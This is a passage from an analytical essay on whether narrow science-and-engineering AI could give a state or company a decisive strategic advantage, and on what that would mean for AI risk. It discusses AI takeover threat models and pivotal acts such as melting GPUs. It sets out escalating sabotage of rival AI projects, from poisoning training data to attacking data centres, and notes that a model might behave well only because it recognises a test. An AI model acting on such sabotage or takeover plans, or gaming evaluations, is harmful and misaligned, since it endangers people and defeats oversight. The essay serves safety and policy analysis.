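| American models over Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Closed models over open-weight models | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
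| Closed models over open-weight models at hacking | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. None of the 17 models that have led since then did so for 100 days. But a company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, which kept the company at the top for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

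Closed models' lead over open-weight models may also be longer than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model must score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

Open-weight models trailed closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in 2026. AISI cautions that this trend does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements it saw in two closed models in April 2026. British and American government institutes later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder, it did better than the previous open-weight leader but was far behind the best American models at offensive hacking.

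Suppose a country gets an AI that can design a decisive weapon, its rival gets one seven months later, and each then needs two years to build the weapon. The first country has the weapon after 24 months and the rival after 31, so the leader has seven months to make it in quantity, train people to use it and force the rival to submit. If the rival stole the finished design, it could skip the leader's failed experiments and catch up sooner.

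Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that a short lead could be enough for dominance if technology were advancing very quickly. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) considers a future in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but progresses 10 to 100 times faster. He suggested that a 30-year lead was probably enough in the industrial era. If the lead a country needs shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in the AI scenario.

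On this argument, a four-month lead could be very valuable. If progress were 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, four months would equal about 33 years of industrial-era progress. If it were only 10 times faster, four months would equal about three years, well short of the 30 that Kokotajlo had in mind.

But faster progress might also shorten the leads. If AI also made imitation 100 times faster, the rival would catch up in little more than a day, and the leader would be no better off than before. The leader could respond by keeping its best ideas secret, and spies would have less time to steal them. Kokotajlo later decided that a key argument in his original essay had an important flaw, and he recommended leaving the essay out of a review of posts from 2019.

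### Adoption by armed forces

An army can have a new technology for years before it learns to use it well. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many other technologies, than like a weapon. He was writing about narrow AI, systems designed for limited tasks, and thought its military effect would depend mainly on how organisations used it.

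His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. British admirals had spent their careers on battleships, so they saw the carrier's planes mostly as a way to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a floating airfield whose planes attacked targets themselves. Similarly, Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940, but Germany had a better way of using them together.

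Horowitz explains such cases with adoption capacity theory. A military innovation spreads more slowly if it costs a lot or requires an organisation to change a lot, and the organisations that do adopt it gain more. To use AI to help run battles, an army would need to recruit, train and promote people who understand both military operations and the software. It might also have to replace a few expensive aircraft with swarms of cheap drones, which would threaten the status of its pilots. Horowitz thinks the strongest armies are at particular risk of failing to adapt because they believe they are already ahead.

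Some inventions require much less organisational change. Horowitz contrasts drone swarms with Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse video from drones. Maven helped existing units do their existing jobs, so nobody's career depended on stopping it. A narrow technical AI that found submarines in data the navy already collected would be similar. Reorganisation is therefore less of an obstacle for such inventions, which rivals would also find hardest to notice.

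Horowitz's examples may also exaggerate how much organisation matters. In 1940, both sides had the same kinds of equipment, so the difference had to come from something else. A technology that only one side has could matter more. Horowitz notes that the machine gun was useful for attacking when only one side had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War when both sides did. He expects AI to spread quickly if armies can adapt commercial products, and more slowly if the most important uses are purely military. Even for AI with general intelligence, he doubts that one country would get far enough ahead to make its lead permanent before others caught up.

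Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, take the possibility of a sudden lead more seriously in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The first problem is that AI might produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive military advantage as soon as it appears. Their example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return. But they think technological breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons. Like Horowitz, they conclude that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than being first to invent it.

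### Response by rivals

As a country gets closer to dominance, its rivals have stronger reasons to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would act before the leader had finished building its AI.

They distinguish two levels of superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly", which is close to a decisive strategic advantage, would have overcome those weapons too and could do what it liked with everyone else. Rivals would regard a project that aimed at a strategic monopoly as a threat to their survival, because its owner could dominate them if it succeeded, and the AI might destroy them if its owner lost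 control of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, each country refrains from trying to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, because it expects them to sabotage the attempt.

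"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly aggressive measures a rival could take against an AI project. The rival would start by spying on the developers. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make the computer chips fail more often, so that the AI turned out worse than its developers expected. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Finally, it would threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

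A country could try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the project during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could compromise the data centres however deep they were.

To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that countries explain in advance what they would do at each step, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. An inspector, possibly an AI, could check that a data centre was running ordinary services and not training a dangerous system. Without inspections, a country might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

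Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that mutual sabotage would work. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on a judgement about what somebody else's software will soon be able to do. It may not know when a project has become dangerous enough to attack, and the project's owner may not know where the limit is either. Sabotage might also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

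The historical precedents in the paper are also mixed. It mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Countries have bombed other countries' nuclear facilities, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but the countries attacked did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would hit a country that does.

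The threat of sabotage might deter a government even if nobody were sure that a rival would carry it out. A government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one facility has to worry about a rival that could ruin it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that attacks that only degrade training would be hard to distinguish from bad luck, since training often goes wrong anyway.

Developing a narrow technical AI could be harder to deter than developing the systems the paper describes. Some technical systems can be trained with little computing power. DeepMind trained its 2020 version of AlphaFold in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which would fit easily in an ordinary data centre. A system that covered all of science would need far more computing power, but an inspector who found a model designing magnetic sensors might still be unable to tell whether they were for brain scanners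 or for hunting submarines. A rival might therefore not learn of a weapons project until it encountered the weapon.

### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that could build atomic bombs. Declassified US figures show that it had few at first.

| End of year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
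| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The United States produced atomic bombs more slowly than it could have. In August 1945, army planners expected to make about three a month, which would have given them about 50 by the end of 1946. After the war, many scientists went home and the plutonium reactors developed faults. The bombs were also hard to use. A team of about 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In early 1948, the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, and these needed bases in Britain or elsewhere to reach most Soviet targets.

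The air force also had to learn how to fight with the new weapon. In January 1949, more than three years after the United States built the bomb, General Curtis LeMay, the new commander of the American bomber force, ordered his crews to practise an attack on Dayton, Ohio. They had to fly at high altitude, at night and in bad weather, and find their targets by radar. No crew completed the mission as planned.

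American leaders also chose not to press their advantage very hard. In 1946, the government offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. In 1948, President Truman refused to transfer custody of the bombs from a civilian agency to the armed forces. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea.

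The American atomic monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking risks. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade almost a year later, after the United States and Britain had shown that they could supply the city by air.

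On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied the American design, which it had obtained from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. American intelligence agencies had thought 1953 was the most likely date, so the United States expected its monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. Turchin's point that a leader may not know how far ahead it is applies here too. But even with a stolen design, Soviet engineers needed four years, partly because they had to find uranium and build reactors. Production difficulties had also delayed the American arsenal.

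The American atomic monopoly was probably never a decisive strategic advantage. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee didn't think that this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

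The United States may have had a decisive advantage even though it chose not to use it. A government determined to rule the world might have kept its scientists at work, built bombs at the wartime rate and bombed Soviet nuclear sites before they could produce anything. That might have prevented the Soviet bomb. But to dominate the Soviet Union, the United States would probably also have had to defeat and occupy it, soon after a war, when most American soldiers wanted to go home.

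In some respects, the United States came closer to a decisive advantage after its monopoly ended. In 1950, it had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. For much of the following decade, the American lead in bombs and bombers was enormous. But by then, even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed cities in Western Europe, and later in the United States.

An invention from a narrow technical AI might not have the same weaknesses. A cyberweapon wouldn't need a reactor, and its owner could copy it thousands of times in a few seconds, so it would avoid the production delays that limited the American arsenal. But those delays also protected against imitation, and a rival who obtained a copy of the cyberweapon could reproduce it just as quickly.

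### Which obstacles require an understanding of people

Hendrycks and colleagues separate "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing as people respond to each attempted solution. They class designing a drone and fixing known security flaws as tame, and reorganising an army to use the drone and catching a disloyal employee as wicked. A narrow technical AI could help with most of the tame problems, but many of the wicked ones require a model of human behaviour, which it would not have.

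| Obstacle | Work a narrow technical AI could do | Work that requires understanding people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment and production | Plan tests, run laboratory robots, design factories | Hire and train staff, win funding and permission |
| Imitation | Encrypt files, find software flaws | Detect spies, keep employees loyal, stop companies from selling the technology |
| Adoption | Make a device fit existing equipment | Persuade officers, change who gets promoted, anticipate an enemy's tactics |
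| Response by rivals | Strengthen data centres against attack | Judge what rivals know, make threats and promises they believe |

Much of the work in the experiment and production stages is physical, while adoption and rivals' responses depend much more on people.

For a state, the gaps in the last column may not matter much, because it already employs diplomats, generals and spies. But they would do the social work at human speed, while the AI produced inventions much faster. If a lead lasts seven months and an army needs three years to change how it trains and promotes officers, the lead will be over before the army is ready. The state would do better to choose inventions that a small group could build in secret and that existing units could use with little retraining. A rival's general-purpose model, even if it were somewhat worse at engineering, might also help with the spying, the reorganisation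 and the negotiations.

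## Could the holder use such an advantage to reduce the risk from AI?

Hubinger hoped that whoever gained a decisive advantage from STEM AI would use it to invest heavily in aligning the more general systems that come later. This is a modest plan, since the holder would only have to become rich and powerful and then choose to spend its money on alignment, without conquering anybody or shutting anything down.

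### What money could buy

Money would help with some of the work, because alignment researchers need salaries and many of their experiments need expensive computing power. A very rich holder could also hire engineers away from projects that make AI more capable.

Money helps less if the field is short of good ideas. A funder who wants a better battery can offer a prize and test the entries. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI much smarter than its developers would stay under their control, so the funder may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a funder who is worried about human extinction and offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers apply with papers they know they can finish, such as one on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. That paper might be useful, but it wouldn't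 make a superintelligence any safer.

Time may also be scarcer than money. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after somebody builds it. After that, he expected so many groups to have it that one of them would destroy the world. A larger research budget wouldn't extend the period when only a few groups have AGI. However, a holder with no close rival could spend an extra year testing its own system, and a dominant state might be able to make everybody else wait too, though that would take much more than investment.

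### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls an action that would get humanity out of this danger a pivotal act. Arbital defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

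Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. An action that raises the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is desirable but not pivotal. By this standard, funding alignment research would be pivotal only if it greatly improved the odds of a good outcome.

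The meaning of "pivotal act" has changed. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as successes, so an AI that killed everyone would have been a pivotal event. Researchers had no word for the successes alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for actions that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post by the LessWrong user Raemon, suggests that most people picked up the term from context, rather than from the definition, after the institute published a series of conversations in 2021. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people took it to mean using AGI to take over the world. Others use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years, although a delay would qualify only if somebody had a good plan for using the time.

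One of Arbital's examples would suit a narrow technical AI. The AI is not allowed to model human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machines. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thinking takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing against the rest of the world. The plan assumes the AI could build such a device without simulating whole brains to test it.

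### Could a theorem save the world?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed what kind of AI could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that builds self-replicating molecular machines and uses them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip that most developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this. He meant the example to show how powerful an act would have to be, and he had a safer one in mind that he didn't describe.

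Ngo suggested using AI to do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than engineering molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Hubinger proposed STEM AI for similar reasons. If an AI has to do something extremely powerful, it may be safer for it to think about molecules than about people.

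Ngo then asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible. Human mathematicians pursue goals, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, but a machine might work differently. A neural network could memorise a huge number of fairly shallow patterns about which steps tend to work, while a separate program used those patterns to search for a proof. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a network with a search like this, and the company's AlphaProof later did something similar for mathematics. Such a system might prove theorems far better than any person without thinking about itself or wanting anything in the outside world.

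Users of an AI that writes formal proofs wouldn't have to trust it, because a simple program can check the proofs. The later AI safety plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the same property, and the paper notes that the check works even if the AI that wrote the proof is misaligned.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure a mathematical AI would stay harmless. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for tasks such as chipping hand axes and dealing with other people, so he suspected the underlying abilities overlap. He compared the problem to training a system to drive red cars very well and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. Ngo thought people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. He pointed out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could do some reasoning without seeming to pursue goals. Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-3 showed much, because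 it relied on so many shallow patterns.

STEM AI would have to do science and engineering as well as mathematics, and Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. People also have to understand and judge many of the results. Ngo replied that these were matters of degree, and that an AI could learn a lot from a file of particle-collider data without knowing much about its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analysed data people had collected would be safer than one that ran experiments, but he knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

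He also didn't know which theorem a mathematical AI could prove to reduce the risk. He thought such an AI would give humanity a plausible chance of survival if aliens offered to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He told Ngo that if somebody found a theorem that would help without such an offer, this would immediately become the most important line of research.

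Arbital describes a very cautious design in which an AI can only prove theorems that its operators chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn that the theorem is provable but never read anything the AI wrote. This makes it very hard for the AI to do harm, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if we learned it was provable.

An obvious candidate is a theorem stating that a particular AI design is aligned, but such a theorem is hard to write down. Yudkowsky's standard example of an alignment problem is getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. To turn this into a theorem, researchers would have to define the world and what it means to destroy it precisely enough for a computer.

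They might ask for less, such as a program that always chooses the best action when given an accurate list of possible actions and how good the results of each would be. Such a program is trivial, because it only has to pick the highest number on the list. Nearly all the difficulty is in making the list. Researchers would have to predict what each action would do to the world and decide how good that would be, and if they could do this, they wouldn't have much need for the theorem.

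### The Math AI plan

In April 2022, a forum user called azsantosk tried to find a use for a mathematical AI that didn't depend on one world-saving theorem. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* assumes an AI that produces proofs a computer can check and is also very good at computer science, provided that its users define each task formally. The plan has three steps:

1. **Make money.** The owners use the AI to solve valuable problems in finance, materials science, nuclear energy and other fields. They prepare by working out in advance which theorems would be profitable. Finance might pay first and fund the rest.
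2. **Gather intelligence.** The money pays for an international agency that looks for dangerous AI research. The AI helps by trying to break common forms of encryption and finding software flaws that nobody else knows about.
3. **Enforce a ban.** The agency wins international recognition and works with friendly governments to stop the research it finds.

The author's earlier version of the plan aimed to make at least $100 billion. The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so that sum could fund both for four years. The author also thought that a new single-purpose agency could avoid the bureaucracy, lobbying and shifting priorities of government agencies.

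One commenter objected that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and another for saving the world with it. The commenter said that many clever people already look for ways to make money with AI, and that it might be easier to ask a billionaire or a government. The author agreed and added that people could do this immediately, without waiting for a mathematical AI. The AI is then much less important to the plan, although it might still help with the codebreaking.

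Another commenter warned that an AI earning $100 billion would attract thieves, some willing to use valuable secret software flaws to steal it. The author replied that the AI would be kept off the internet inside a shielded enclosure, and that only a state would be likely to succeed in stealing it. But states are the most likely to try, since the agency would be spying on their research.

The author admitted spending much less time on the ban than on the other steps. The agency would try to persuade states with major AI projects to stop, and might reward governments that helped it. To prevent people from building dangerous AI at home, it would seek an agreement to limit computing power, perhaps by allowing only closely monitored cloud companies to own the most advanced chips. Turchin hoped a dominant state would set up something similar, a global AI police.

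This step is almost entirely political, and a mathematical AI couldn't do much of it. The earlier steps could also make it harder, because the agency would need other countries to accept its moral authority after it had broken their codes and read their secrets. The author wanted the agency to have the standing of an international organisation while governments had little influence over its decisions, but governments are unlikely to give police powers to an organisation they can't control.

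### One act or many

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act could be harmful. He was thinking of AI companies that plan to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example by hacking into rivals' computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear an attack and hurry to build AGI first. If several companies had such plans, each would have another reason to neglect safety.

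Critch also expected trouble inside the company. It would have to hire people willing to break the law and attack other companies for the greater good. An employee like that might decide the greater good required stealing the AI. As the company got closer to having a powerful weapon, the staff would also feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage between states, which suggests that Critch's worry about rivals is realistic.

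Critch didn't think the company would need to act alone. Before it had AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. He supported developing ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies to be the ones planning it.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many institutions could bring about the same change gradually, through what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", in which companies and governments would make the internet much more secure and build a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Different countries would design, build and install different parts. Critch thought this would be safer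 because no single group would change the whole world at once, and rivals would have less reason to panic.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter, an engineer, pointed out that a false alarm could mean firing a weapon into another country.

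These are serious problems for the immune system, but Critch offered it as a simplified illustration and set aside whether it would work. His argument about fear and rivalry doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky's example raises the same questions, since somebody would have to stop people from making new GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that no act is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Critch agreed but concluded that nobody should try to do all of it alone.

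Another commenter replied that a slow process can be dangerous too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by restricting testing, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a company that waited for many institutions to agree might avoid causing a disaster itself but give somebody else time to cause one.

Another objection was that thinking in terms of pivotal acts leads people to overlook small changes that add up. Suppose a fifth of the remaining careless AI developers begin to take safety seriously each year. After five years, two thirds of the original group will have changed. That would be a large improvement if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but the remaining third would still be far too many if one is enough to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Critch therefore disagree partly about how much safety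 the world needs, as well as how to achieve it.

### Making cooperation more attractive

Eric Drexler thinks advanced engineering could make rivals more willing to cooperate. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he expects AI to bring "hypercapability", the ability to design, build and deploy almost any complex system quickly and on a large scale. States could use it to protect themselves instead of trying to dominate one another.

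Drexler doubts that any state could be confident of winning an AI arms race. It wouldn't know how fast AI would improve, what weapons its rivals might invent, or how a war would go if both sides used AI. If it did become confident, a rival might attack first. AI could also make everyone so much richer that a secure share of the gains would be worth more than a gamble on taking everything.

Suppose that two equally strong states can either agree to split the gains or race for all of them. A race has a 20% chance of destroying both. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win everything. Racing gives each state 40% of the gains on average, while the agreement gives each 50%. A state would expect to do better by racing only if it thought it had more than a 62.5% chance of winning a race that didn't destroy both.

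The calculation assumes that twice as much wealth is twice as good. A state that was already enormously rich might value the second half of that wealth much less than the first, which would make the agreement more attractive. But a state sure of winning would expect 80% of the gains from racing. Cooperation depends on neither side being confident that it is ahead, so a decisive strategic advantage would remove one of the main reasons to cooperate.

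Each state would also need to know that the other was keeping to the agreement. Drexler suggests that AI could help by producing software and supply chains that both could inspect, and methods of checking for weapons without revealing every secret. States could then build so many defences that existing weapons no longer threatened them. His proposal doesn't require defence to be cheaper than attack, because an agreement could allow far more defensive weapons than offensive ones.

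Narrow technical AI could do much of this engineering. But missile defences also make a first strike more effective, so a state that finished its own well before its rival might look as though it was preparing to attack. To avoid this, the two would have to build at a similar pace and let each other inspect their progress.

Drexler wants researchers to prepare detailed plans and discuss them unofficially with people in rival countries, so that governments can use the plans once they are frightened enough to change course. In his scenario, urgency then overcomes the usual bureaucratic delays. He explains less about why frightened governments would choose cooperation over a faster arms race. He expects AI to help them negotiate and recognise shared interests, but that requires modelling what people want, so diplomats or a general-purpose AI would have to do it instead of a narrow technical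 AI.

### Who would constrain the holder?

All of these plans rely on somebody using great power well. Hubinger's version needs the holder to spend its money on alignment even if it could earn more by building the next AI quickly. The plans that involve force also need the holder to judge correctly when force is justified.

That judgement depends on how dangerous the holder thinks AI is. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal task with a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing over a billion people. This makes sense if the alternative is almost certain extinction, as he believed. Someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe without the act at 10% would think the act could make it up to five times as likely. If the holder acts on its own estimate alone, everyone else is exposed to the consequences of any error in it.

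By definition, other countries couldn't force the holder of a decisive strategic advantage to change its mind. Its own courts, legislature, army or employees might be able to, but an advantage that depends on AI could weaken these checks, since the holder would need fewer people to cooperate. A promise to give up the power later would also be hard to believe. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union rejected the United States' promise to give up its atomic bombs.

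Any limits on the holder would therefore have to be in place before it gained the advantage. For example, a government could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the AI's inventions, or let foreign inspectors into the project from the start. Such limits would make it harder for one leader to misuse the technology, but they would also slow the project and show rivals more of its work. A government that accepted all of them might never gain a decisive advantage.

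## Would narrow technical AI speed up AI development more than alignment?

Even if the holder of a decisive advantage behaved well, the technology behind its advantage could make the world more dangerous by helping others build AI. Hubinger raised this problem for developers who want their first advanced AI to help them align their second. He thought STEM AI would suit them poorly because it improves technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment.

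He didn't list the technologies he had in mind. Better computer chips and cheaper energy are obvious candidates, because they let a developer do more computation for the same money. Better training algorithms also help, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. These gains multiply, so if the computing for a dangerous system costs $10 billion today, chips ten times cheaper and algorithms ten times more efficient would reduce the cost to $100 million. Many more companies and governments could afford that, but they would know no more than before about how to control the system.

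### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Hubinger called this outcome a vulnerable world, a term from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly helps people, a grey one does both good and harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* holds that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*), unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and at least a few people would use a destructive technology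 if they had it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which physicists found a way to release the energy of a nuclear weapon with glass, metal and an electric current. Real nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which, luckily for humanity, are very hard to produce. In an essay for Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe write that the destruction in this alternative history would stop only when the world was too ruined to make more bombs, and that it could start again whenever people relearned how to make the ingredients.

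Powerful AI is also difficult to make now, and Hubinger worries that a STEM AI's inventions would make it easy. This would be worse than Bostrom's example in one respect. A bomb that is easy to make is dangerous because somebody will want to use it, but a misaligned AI could cause a disaster even if everyone who built one meant well.

The urn metaphor can mislead, because it suggests that inventions arrive at random and that each is either safe or dangerous forever. People choose what to research, and one invention can make another less dangerous, as a vaccine does for a virus. Good alignment methods might likewise make powerful AI less dangerous, so it matters a lot whether they are developed first.

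### A model of the race

Suppose that alignment needs *A* years of work at today's pace and that building dangerous AI needs *C* years. A new tool makes alignment research *a* times faster and the development of dangerous AI *c* times faster. Dangerous AI then arrives after *C*/*c* years. By that time, the share of the alignment work that researchers have finished is:

(*C*/*A*) × (*a*/*c*)

The table uses *A* = 20 and *C* = 10.

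| Effect of the tool | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment work finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 years | 50% |
| *c* = 5, *a* = 1 | 2 years | 10% |
| *c* = 5, *a* = 4 | 2 years | 40% |
| *c* = 5, *a* = 5 | 2 years | 50% |
| *c* = 2, *a* = 4 | 5 years | 100% |

Hubinger thinks STEM AI can't do alignment research, which would make *a* equal to 1. If the tool also makes AI development five times faster, the share of alignment research finished in time falls from 50% to 10%. A tool can still do harm if it makes alignment research four times faster but AI development five times faster (*a* = 4, *c* = 5), because researchers then finish less alignment research in time than they would have without it. To finish all of it in time, they would need a tool that speeds up alignment research at least twice as much as AI development.

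The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much work alignment needs. The share of the work that gets finished is also different from the chance of a good outcome, because the last tenth might be what prevents a catastrophe, or the first half might provide most of the protection.

In the model, the two kinds of research are independent, but each can help the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of alignment research, and it helped companies turn language models into products. Cheaper chips also let safety researchers run more experiments. Some alignment problems may appear only in systems that are nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, and researchers can't study those problems until somebody builds such systems. If much of the work has to wait until then, faster AI development does less harm than the model implies, because the lost years would not have been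 very productive.

The model also assumes that nobody pauses. Suppose developers stop for two years just before they build dangerous AI, while alignment research continues. Without the tool, the pause raises the share of alignment research that is finished from 50% to 60%. With the tool, which makes alignment research four times faster, the pause raises that share from 40% to 80%. A pause is therefore worth more once researchers have good tools, if somebody can enforce it.

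Finally, the amounts of work may not be fixed. A more capable AI might be harder to align, so *A* could grow as developers advance. The tool might also arrive late. If it appears after five years, with *c* = 5 and *a* = 1, dangerous AI arrives one year after the tool, and researchers have finished 30% of the alignment work by then instead of 10%.

Governments need time as well, and a technical tool would do little to speed them up. If an international agreement takes three years to negotiate, governments have time for it when dangerous AI is ten years away but not when it is two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this difficulty with a thought experiment in which people live through the past century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

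### Which research is easier to score?

The main reason to expect *c* to be larger than *a* is that a computer can score much of the work that makes AI more capable. It can time a program, measure a chip's power use in a simulation, or check how well a model predicts text after an hour of training. An AI can then try thousands of changes and keep the best. No computer can similarly score whether a system smarter than its developers would behave well when nobody could check its work.

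In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect the same difference within AI development. They think AI will help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

Suppose a computer can score 90% of the work towards dangerous AI but only 50% of alignment research, and a tool makes all the scored work almost instant without speeding up the rest. By Amdahl's law, *c* then approaches 10 and *a* approaches 2. With the earlier values of *A* and *C*, the finished share of alignment research falls from 50% to 10%.

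But some safety research has good metrics too. Researchers can count how often known attacks defeat a model's safeguards. They can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an inspection tool finds it, or have a computer check a proof that a program meets its specification. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that did well on one alignment problem with a numerical score. Alignment researchers also do most of their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for a clinical trial or a particle accelerator. However, a high score on known problems might not carry over to a much more capable system, which might behave well only because it recognised the test.

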